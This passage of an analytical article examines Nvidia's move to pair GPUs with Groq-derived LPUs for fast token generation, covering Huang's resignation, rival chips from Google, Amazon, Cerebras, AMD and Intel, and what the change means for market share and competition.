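Sales are consistent with this. Shilov reports that Vera Rubin, the platform built around the new GPU, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. Huang suggested that even customers with a lot of valuable coding work use Groq's chips for perhaps a quarter of a data centre. LPUs also need GPUs to run very large models, so they supplement GPUs more than they replace them.

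The simulations are the weak point because they rank chips by whatever goal the engineers choose. Huang said that until recently higher throughput was always better, and a chip like Groq's would lose any comparison based on throughput. Once Nvidia also valued speed per user, it paid billions of dollars to license the same kind of chip, so "provably worse" can only have meant worse for Nvidia's goals at the time.

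Nvidia also kept promoting a single architecture while it was exploring an exception to it. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company's "singular architecture" played a key role in all three shifts in computing that Huang described, the third being the rise of agents. The Groq deal followed five weeks later.

Nvidia's priorities have therefore changed much less than its advice to customers. In 2025 it told them to buy one kind of chip and decide later what to run on it. A customer who buys LPX has to decide in advance how much of the data center to reserve for generating tokens quickly.

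### Whether the LPU is turning into a kind of GPU

Nvidia plans to bring the two lines closer together. Huang said Nvidia would integrate Groq into CUDA, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes two planned hardware changes. In 2027, the LP35 is due to adopt the 4-bit number format that Nvidia's GPUs use, and in 2028, the LP40 is due to adopt NVLink.

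The second step matters more because NVLink might let the LP40 work without the FPGAs that now connect LPUs to GPUs and to their own host CPU.

Their memory may become more alike too. Stacked DRAM would give the LPU more capacity, which is what it lacks most, and GPUs could gain bandwidth in a similar way. In Sequoia's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, says he expects chipmakers to start stacking memory directly on processors in the next few years and bandwidth to rise enormously.

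The biggest remaining difference would be the LPU's fixed timetable, which NVLink could make harder to keep. NVLink connects GPUs through switches, where transfers may have to wait for one another. Nvidia will have to make this traffic predictable for LPUs or accept looser timing. Looser timing would remove part of what makes the LPU fast.

CUDA doesn't remove the difference either, because existing GPU programs probably won't run on LPUs. Customers would have one supplier and one set of tools, but they would still have to plan GPU and LPU capacity separately.

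### More work for every new model

Adding LPUs means someone has to compile part of each new model for them, tune the rest for GPUs and find the best way to divide the work. The results don't last long. Dylan Patel says most of the software libraries for serving models change about twice a week. SemiAnalysis reruns its inference benchmark every day, on about 15 types of chip and in many configurations, because results go out of date so quickly. Because GPUs and LPUs share every layer, an improvement on one side can also change the best way to divide the work.

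AI has reduced this cost. Dylan Patel thinks Nvidia's software advantage has partly disappeared because models now write code so well. He thinks large labs can pick the best hardware and have AI help write the software for it. This makes LPUs cheaper for Nvidia to support, but also makes it easier for customers to leave CUDA.

Better software can't make every model run well on every chip, because designers shape models to suit particular chips. According to Dylan Patel, DeepSeek chose the sizes of the experts in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and those in V4 to suit Blackwell and a Huawei chip. Google's TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, although they are excellent for models designed for them. Even Google's own models run much worse on TPUs older than the generation they were designed for.

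GPUs have this problem too, as DeepSeek's change from Hopper to Blackwell shows. But many developers of open models design for Nvidia's GPUs, which gives companies that use those models a reason to rent the same hardware. Few developers will design a model around LPUs until many customers have them.

Models may also become too large for the LPU. Dylan Patel doubts that SRAM chips such as Groq's and Cerebras' could run a model of more than ten trillion parameters with a very long context. He notes that the labs earn most of their revenue from their best models, even when these cost more.

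Nvidia avoids part of the problem by leaving the KV caches on the GPUs. But at one byte per parameter, the weights of a ten-trillion-parameter model would fill 20,000 LP30s, or nearly 80 racks. Four-bit weights would halve that. As models become sparser, GPUs run their experts less efficiently, which favours the LP30, but sparser models are often larger overall and so need more LP30s to hold them.

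### When a mixture of chips is worth buying

An operator with identical GPUs can move them between tasks as traffic changes. In the Dynamo test by Mitra and colleagues, doing so produced 1.5 times as much useful output as the best fixed division of GPUs between tasks. Under the same conditions, separate chips that forced a fixed division would have to do 1.5 times as much work per dollar to match the identical GPUs. The test used a small model and traffic that varied ninefold, so a large service with steady traffic should lose less from a fixed division.

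In the earlier example, a cluster of 90 GPUs needed 70 for prefill and 20 for decode when users accepted slow output, but 30 for prefill and 60 for decode when they wanted fast output. If the operator instead bought 20 GPUs and enough prefill chips to do the work of the other 70, it would have only a third of the decode capacity it needed when users wanted fast output. Operators can avoid most of this loss by buying only a few specialised chips.

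With prefill chips equal to 30 GPUs, plus 60 real GPUs, it can handle both situations. When prefill demand is high, 40 of the GPUs help with it. The prefill chips are always busy, and the operator saves

$$\text{saving} = s_{\min}\,(1 - c)$$

as a share of what 90 GPUs would cost. Here $s_{\min}$ is the smallest share of the cluster that prefill ever needs, and $c$ is the cost of a prefill chip relative to a GPU for the same amount of prefill. In the example, $s_{\min}$ is one third. If prefill chips cost half as much, the operator saves a sixth, or about 17%. The formula leaves out the extra software, spare parts and staff, which could easily cost a small operator more than that.

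The method works for CPX because a GPU can take over CPX's work, but it doesn't work for LPUs at the speeds Nvidia built them for. If more customers want 1,000 tokens per second than the LPUs can serve, GPUs can only serve the rest more slowly. The operator has to keep spare LPUs or turn some of those customers away. When demand falls, the spare LPUs are hard to reuse because they are poor at ordinary work.

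Vera carries the least risk of this kind. It is a general-purpose processor, so an operator that buys too many for agents can use the rest for databases or scientific computing.

All this depends on knowing the smallest share in advance. The operator has to guess it when ordering, and Nvidia has to guess it years earlier, when it starts designing the chip. CPX shows how wrong these guesses can be. Nvidia designed it for very long prompts, which agents do send, but caching can remove most of the work of processing them. With the coding traffic that SemiAnalysis recorded, an operator that estimated its prefill needs from prompt length would have planned for more than a hundred times the actual amount.

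### What has happened since Huang resigned

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said this followed the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, according to Kerravala. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive.

On 17 November, Huang said he would be "honored" to return, as Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Hours later, Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Nvidia has started looking for a successor, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney.

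Nvidia has kept to the plan so far. Kress said in Nvidia's results that "our roadmap is on track", and Kerravala reports that this roadmap runs to the Feynman generation in 2028, with supply agreements to the end of the decade. The version Nvidia presented in March includes new LPUs in both 2027 and 2028, and a successor to the Vera CPU, called Rosa, which again prioritizes single-thread speed. Rosa is due two years after Vera, whereas Nvidia used to take four years between CPUs.

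Kress also raised the growth forecast for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The increase suggests Nvidia sees no sign of customers holding back, but the forecast covers the whole company and doesn't show how many LPUs Nvidia expects to sell.

The assurance came only five days after the resignation, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia's plans for 2028. CPX disappeared from the roadmap six months after its launch, even though Huang was still in charge. The LP35 is probably safe because it is a small update due next year. The LP40 is a much bigger investment, with a new factory, new connections and new memory, and the next chief executive may still be able to cut it back.

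Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown that it can carry out its plans without Huang, but not who will set its direction. That uncertainty matters more for LPUs than for GPUs, because Nvidia adopted LPUs on Huang's judgement about what customers would pay for. Huang told Stratechery that it was his job to come up with a "unifying theory" of what Nvidia builds and why. A successor less sure about the market for fast tokens could move the LPU budget to GPUs, where Huang said he would put any extra money.

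## What the change means for competition in AI chips

Some of Nvidia's main rivals now also divide AI work between different chips, though in different ways. Google makes one chip for training and another for serving models. Amazon runs prefill on one chip and decode on another. Cerebras builds its whole system for speed. AMD still offers one main GPU design for every kind of AI work. Intel has announced an inference-only chip whose main attraction is cheap memory.

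### Google and Amazon

Google launched its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026 as two chips. TPU 8t is for training, and TPU 8i is for serving models and for the stages of training in which a model generates a lot of text. The two chips are closely related, but *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the 8t can do about a quarter more 4-bit arithmetic per second, while the 8i has a third more HBM and about a third more memory bandwidth. The 8i also has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as the 8t and not far short of the Groq 3 LPU's 500.

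Google wants to keep KV caches in that SRAM. At 100 kilobytes per token, the figure used in earlier sections, one chip's SRAM holds only about 3,800 tokens, so a long context needs either many chips or the slower HBM.

The connections between the chips probably matter more. Data may need 16 hops to cross 1,024 chips in Google's usual layout, a grid whose edges wrap around, but at most seven in the 8i's layout. A new unit on each chip also combines partial results from the cores, which Gupta and Mugazambi say cuts the delay of that step by a factor of five. Delays like these keep GPUs far below the speed their memory allows, and Google is reducing them without giving up HBM. Google promises up to 80% more performance per dollar than its previous TPU, particularly for fast output from large mixture-of-experts models.

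Google says each chip can still do both training and serving, so an operator with too many of one kind can use them for the other job. Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026) notes that Google also split its fifth-generation TPU into two versions, v5p and v5e, before largely returning to a single design.

At the Hot Chips conference in August, Google said that a wider range of applications had increased the need for separate chips and that mixture-of-experts models had added a lot of traffic between chips, according to ServeTheHome. Chips take years to design, so Google must have decided on separate chips well before Nvidia announced its LPU.

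Amazon went further on 13 March 2026, three days before Nvidia introduced the Groq 3 LPU, by announcing a service that combines its own Trainium chips with Cerebras' CS-3 systems (Amazon, 2026). Trainium processes the prompt and sends the KV cache over Amazon's network to the Cerebras system, which generates the answer. Cerebras says this gives Amazon's customers five times as much high-speed output, presumably compared with using Cerebras' hardware for both phases.

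On 1 December Amazon announced its own chip for decode, an SRAM chip that it pairs with Trainium3 in a system called Trainium3SR (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, runs at 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and at up to 2,200 on the combined system. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, SemiAnalysis).

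This is a harder test than the one Artificial Analysis ran on Nvidia's LPX, which used a model with 31 billion parameters. But Amazon's 2,200 is a peak, not a median. Amazon also designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Other models may therefore run more slowly on Trainium3SR, which is still in limited preview.

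Amazon's next main chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. 智东西 reports that Amazon is targeting ten times Trainium3's computing performance and five times its memory bandwidth, up from targets of six and four times a year ago. Part of the computing gain probably comes from smaller number formats, because Amazon earlier promised only a threefold improvement with 8-bit numbers. If Amazon meets both new targets, Trainium4 will be able to do twice as many operations as Trainium3 for each byte it reads from memory. That suits training and prefill better than decode, so it would leave more decode work for an SRAM chip.

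### Cerebras

Cerebras makes each processor from most of a silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into many separate chips. According to the prospectus for its stock market listing, the processor is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200 chip and has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 package. That is about 21 petabytes per second, half the bandwidth of a whole LPX rack.

Much of the traffic that LPUs send over cables can stay on Cerebras' processor. Each processor also has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so the two-trillion-parameter model that needs 4,000 LPUs would fit on about 46 Cerebras processors. The company's newest system, the CS-4 from August 2026, combines three processors with a total bandwidth of 129.6 petabytes per second, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*. That is about three times the bandwidth of an LPX rack.

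Cerebras depends heavily on one customer, OpenAI. In January 2026, Cerebras announced that it would install and host 750 megawatts of its hardware for OpenAI, in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal's value at more than $10 billion, but Cerebras's prospectus puts it at more than $20 billion. OpenAI can add another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares.

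Although the agreement was announced in January, SiliconANGLE dates it to December 2025, the month Nvidia licensed Groq's technology. This weakens the evidence that Nvidia acted first. Nvidia may have known or guessed what OpenAI was about to do, though Huang denied it.

Cerebras is still tiny beside Nvidia. It reported revenue of $211 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Nvidia's data centre business takes in that much about every four hours. Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $142 million, but its hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million.

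Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that Cerebras has a $26 billion backlog of orders. At the revenue it expects for 2026, filling those orders would take 27 years, so it has to expand very quickly to deliver what it has already sold.

### AMD and Intel

AMD has stayed closest to Nvidia's old approach. Its Instinct MI455X, the main GPU of its 2026 generation, is for training and both phases of inference. The variants AMD has announced for scientific computing and smaller servers are versions of the same GPU, not separate chips for prefill or decode.

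According to AMD's specification, the MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, 50% more than a Rubin GPU, and a bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes per second, slightly less than Rubin's 22. With the 31-billion-parameter model from earlier sections and 8,192 tokens per user, it has room for about 490 users instead of 310. Each step takes longer, though, so its total output with a full memory would be about the same as Rubin's. The extra memory is more useful for agents with long contexts, because the operator can keep more of the agents' caches on the GPU while the agents run their tools.

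OpenAI also agreed in October 2025 to use six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations, eight times the power of its firm order from Cerebras. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares. AMD has also invested in Cerebras, according to Sacra, so it has a small financial interest in the market for very fast tokens without having designed a chip for it.

Intel announced Crescent Island in October 2025 as a GPU for inference in ordinary air-cooled servers, and planned to give customers samples in the second half of 2026. It is specialised for low cost, with 160 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, the same kind of memory Nvidia's Vera CPU uses, instead of HBM.

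That memory is cheaper but much slower. If Crescent Island had the same bandwidth as Vera, 1.2 terabytes per second, it would need 26 milliseconds to read the weights of the 31-billion-parameter model, which would limit a single user to about 39 tokens per second. A company could process its documents overnight at that speed, but a programmer would find a coding agent very slow. Like Nvidia's original Rubin CPX, the chip only makes sense if a lot of inference can run without HBM.

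The number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte roughly shows how specialised its design is.

| Chip or system | Main purpose | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin CPX (2025 design, shelved) | Prefill | 10,000 |
| Google TPU 8t | Training | 1,900 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | All AI work | 1,500 |
| Google TPU 8i | Serving | 1,200 |
| Groq 3 LPU | Fast decode | 8 |
| Cerebras CS-4 | Fast inference, also training | 6 |

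The first four rows use 4-bit arithmetic, the LPU's figure uses 8-bit arithmetic, and the CS-4's uses its advertised rate, so small differences mean little. The gap between Google's two chips is small, and either could replace the other tolerably well, whereas an LPU is a very poor substitute for a Rubin GPU.

### Nvidia's results and its share of the market

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Its gross margin was 74.8%, which means the products it sold cost it about $29 billion. Its net income was $65.3 billion.

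Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend on what they count. Patel and Singh cite a projection of 70–75% of accelerators. Cerebras's prospectus quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the market was worth $251 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, or $205 billion a year at that rate, which would be roughly 82% of that market. The true share is probably lower, because Bloomberg's total includes only the part of inference that Cerebras could serve, and Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment.

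Nvidia's share of inference alone is harder to estimate. The company's financial results don't separate inference from training, and customers can use the same GPU for both. In February 2024 its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that inference had produced about 40% of Nvidia's data centre revenue over the previous year. That figure is old, and it doesn't measure how much of the world's inference runs on Nvidia's chips.

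Contracts give a better idea of Nvidia's share at individual customers. OpenAI has agreed to take three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia and 750 megawatts from Cerebras, so Nvidia has 80% of the capacity in those two contracts. If OpenAI exercised its full option with Cerebras, Nvidia's share would fall to 60%. Including OpenAI's six-gigawatt contract with AMD would reduce it further, but that contract doesn't separate inference from training.

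Nvidia probably has a smaller share of inference than of training, because a provider only has to adapt a finished model to another chip, while researchers keep changing a model they are training. Google is an exception because it also trains its leading models on TPUs.

Nvidia's share of revenue also exaggerates how much of the work its chips do. With a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges four times what its products cost to make. Suppose cloud companies spent as much making their own chips as Nvidia spent making the ones it sold. Nvidia would then have 80% of the spending but only half of the chips, measured by production cost. Google and Amazon pay somewhat more than the production cost, because they hire other companies to help design and make their chips, but the effect is still large.

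### How much room Nvidia's prices leave

Amazon wants to take advantage of those prices. Xie and colleagues report that it will start selling Trainium3 in 2027 to customers who want the chips in their own data centres. Until now, it has only rented them out. In SemiAnalysis' tests, Trainium3 gave better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300.

A seller with a gross margin $m$ charges

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{cost}}{1-m}$$

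A chip sold at a 75% gross margin is priced at four times its cost, compared with twice its cost at a 50% margin. If a rival accepted 50%, its chip could cost as much to make as Nvidia's, do half the work, and still give customers the same output per dollar spent on chips.

Customers who buy cheaper chips from a rival still have to pay for buildings and power. By Huang's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre costs around $55 billion, of which about $16 billion is for land, power and the building. The remaining $39 billion is for equipment. If a rival's equipment cost half as much, the whole data centre would cost $35.5 billion. To match Nvidia's output per dollar, the rival's equipment would have to produce at least 65% as many tokens as Nvidia's from the same power. Even then, an operator that couldn't get more power would have about a third fewer tokens to sell.

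This makes SemiAnalysis' comparison less worrying for Nvidia than it looks. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, and Nvidia reports that Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, does up to 30 times as much work per watt on coding-agent traffic. If the real gain is even a tenth of that, Trainium3 will have trouble competing with Vera Rubin where power is scarce. It could still compete with Blackwell, or on price where power is easy to get.

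### How Nvidia's entry could close the market

Startups such as Groq and Cerebras were able to compete with Nvidia by generating tokens quickly, which GPUs did poorly. Customers can now buy both fast tokens and cheap ones from Nvidia, which has also hired most of the engineers who might have designed Groq's next chip.

Large cloud companies are also closing this niche to startups. Amazon announced its own decode chip less than nine months after announcing its partnership with Cerebras, so it must have been working on the chip when the partnership began or very soon after. It can now offer a similar service without paying Cerebras. A startup needs cloud companies to reach most customers, but those companies learn from its sales how much demand there is for its product.

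Cerebras recently signed agreements with other customers, Oracle and Microsoft, and its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, expects revenue from Microsoft to begin in early 2027, as Wheatley reports. But the backlog rose by only $1 billion between August and the end of September, which suggests that the new contracts are small. Cerebras's position also isn't secure yet because it has to issue warrants to customers to win their business. In the third quarter, these warrants reduced its reported revenue by $36 million, or about 15%.

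Nvidia can also make its products work better together than with anyone else's. It designs the GPUs, the LPUs, most of the network and the software that divides each model between the chips. A rival may have a better chip for one part of the work and still lose the sale because the customer would have to connect it to the rest of the system.

### Whether customers can take only the parts they want

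Huang told Stratechery that customers could take whichever parts of Nvidia's systems they liked. Whether that is true depends on how often the parts have to exchange data.

| Part to buy elsewhere | Data that crosses to Nvidia's equipment | How practical it is |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of CPUs for agents | Files, commands and results, over Ethernet | Easy |
| A system for all of decode | The KV cache, once per turn | Possible, with software work |
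| Chips for the feed-forward layers | Intermediate results, at almost every layer | Very hard |
| CPUs or GPUs inside an NVL72 rack | Constant traffic over NVLink | Only with Nvidia's cooperation |

Huang is right about the CPU racks. Nvidia sells them separately, and a customer can use racks of AMD or Intel processors instead.

Customers could also realistically buy a different system for decode. The prefill GPUs can send most of the KV cache over an ordinary data centre network while they are still processing the prompt, so the user hardly notices the transfer. Amazon and Cerebras already connect their chips this way, and Nvidia designed Dynamo's transfer library to work with different kinds of hardware. A cloud company could process prompts on Rubin GPUs and generate the answers on Cerebras' processors.

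Splitting the work inside each layer is harder with chips from different companies. In the LPU section's example of a 60-layer model, transfers of 5 microseconds limited each user to about 560 tokens per second. If another company's chips took 20 microseconds for each transfer because nobody had designed the two systems together, the limit would fall to about 280, and the customer would lose half the speed of an expensive chip to the connection.

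Today this connection is Ethernet with an FPGA at the end, so another chipmaker could in principle build something similar. Nvidia plans to replace it with NVLink in 2028. That should make the combination faster, but only Nvidia, or companies it allows to use NVLink, could then supply the other half.

Customers who buy the NVL72 rack get Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs together, and cannot swap the CPUs for cheaper ones. Those who want x86 processors can buy Nvidia's smaller eight-GPU servers, but these lack the connections that make the rack so good at serving large models.

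Nvidia has opened NVLink to some other companies through a programme called NVLink Fusion. Intel's planned x86 processors will use it, and Amazon says it is designing Trainium4 to support it. Amazon could then put its own chips in racks designed around Nvidia's connections. This gives customers more choice of processors, but Nvidia still controls the link and can sell the equipment around it.

Huang's claim is therefore true of whole racks but mostly false of the components inside them. It also leaves out the terms of sale. Even if customers can order each rack separately, Nvidia could offer lower prices or earlier delivery to those who buy the whole set. While GPUs are scarce, earlier delivery may be worth more than a discount.

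### How it could open the market

By selling LPUs, Nvidia concedes that GPUs are a poor way to produce very fast tokens, as its competitors had argued for years. Buyers who accept this from Nvidia have less reason to dismiss it when Cerebras says it. Feldman also sees an opportunity in Nvidia's success, and Wheatley quotes him saying that the long wait for GPUs and their cost help Cerebras sell hardware.

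The LPU also weakens the main reason to stay with CUDA. When one GPU did everything, a customer who left Nvidia had to give up software that already worked on all its machines. Now a customer who wants the fastest token generation has to prepare each model for a second kind of chip, even if it buys that chip from Nvidia. Choosing another supplier's chip therefore adds less work than it used to. But Nvidia supplies the software that connects its LPUs to its GPUs, and a customer who mixes suppliers has to build or buy that part.

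Other companies are also making their chips easier to adopt. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, previously ran on TPUs only through an extra layer of software. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google is now testing native PyTorch support with customers, so that they can move existing models to TPUs without changing them. A team that has written its own GPU kernels would still have to rewrite them.

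Some model developers have begun to design for hardware other than Nvidia's. OpenAI and Cerebras have agreed to design their future models and hardware to suit each other, and Amazon has done the same with its Ergo model and Trainium3SR chip. If leading models begin to run best on other chips, Nvidia will lose some of the advantage it gets from developers designing for its GPUs. OpenAI's models would help Cerebras only where OpenAI runs them. Anyone can run Ergo because its weights are open, and Amazon hopes people will run it on Trainium.

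The largest buyers already use several suppliers. OpenAI has contracts with Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. Amazon has its own chips and an agreement with Cerebras, but *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its cloud division still plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. If all were Rubin GPUs in NVL72 racks, they would use more than five gigawatts, about seven times as much power as OpenAI's firm order from Cerebras.

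So far, buyers have added other suppliers without buying less from Nvidia. That could change if supply catches up with demand. A company that has adapted its models to two or three kinds of chip can shift its next order to the cheapest, or threaten to do so when it negotiates with Nvidia.

Smaller companies have much less to gain from mixing hardware themselves. According to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*, separate systems for prefill and decode are ideal for large, stable workloads, but most customers have a changing mix of work that suits a single system better. A small company that split a few racks between prefill and decode would probably leave part of that hardware idle.

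But most small companies rent models instead of running them. When OpenAI moved its fastest service to Cerebras' chips, its customers only had to choose a different mode and pay for it. Competition between chips can therefore affect the price small companies pay for tokens, even if only a few large companies ever choose the hardware.

### Signs that the market is opening or closing

The clearest evidence that customers can mix chips from different suppliers would be a large cloud company using Nvidia's GPUs to process prompts and another company's chips to generate the answers. Microsoft and Oracle are candidates because both use Nvidia's GPUs and have signed agreements with Cerebras. If they keep the two systems separate and buy LPX for fast tokens on their Nvidia racks, they will have chosen Nvidia's joint design over mixing suppliers.

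A fall in Nvidia's gross margin from 75% to 65% while it sells more GPUs would suggest that cheaper chips are putting pressure on its prices, unless higher costs explain the fall. The two causes are easy to confuse at the moment, as rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that starts in February 2027, according to Shilov. If Nvidia can pass these costs on and keep its margin without losing orders, rivals are not yet a serious constraint.

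Amazon's sales of Trainium3 outside its own cloud will be another test in 2027. Sales to one or two AI labs would add little evidence, since such labs have the engineers to use almost any chip. Orders from ordinary companies, or from cloud providers that now buy only from Nvidia, would show that CUDA no longer keeps customers from buying other companies' chips.

If OpenAI takes up its option with Cerebras for 1.25 gigawatts, it would show that demand for very fast tokens is real and that Nvidia hasn't captured all of it. But a market with one big buyer is fragile. New contracts worth billions from companies that hold no Cerebras warrants would be better evidence that an independent chipmaker can last.

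The terms for connecting other chips to the LP40 in 2028 may matter most to companies hoping to build part of Nvidia's system. If Nvidia publishes how to connect to it, or lets AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs join through NVLink Fusion, customers could combine Nvidia's fast chip with another company's cheap one. If the LP40 works only with Nvidia's own GPUs, customers who want it will have to buy those GPUs too.
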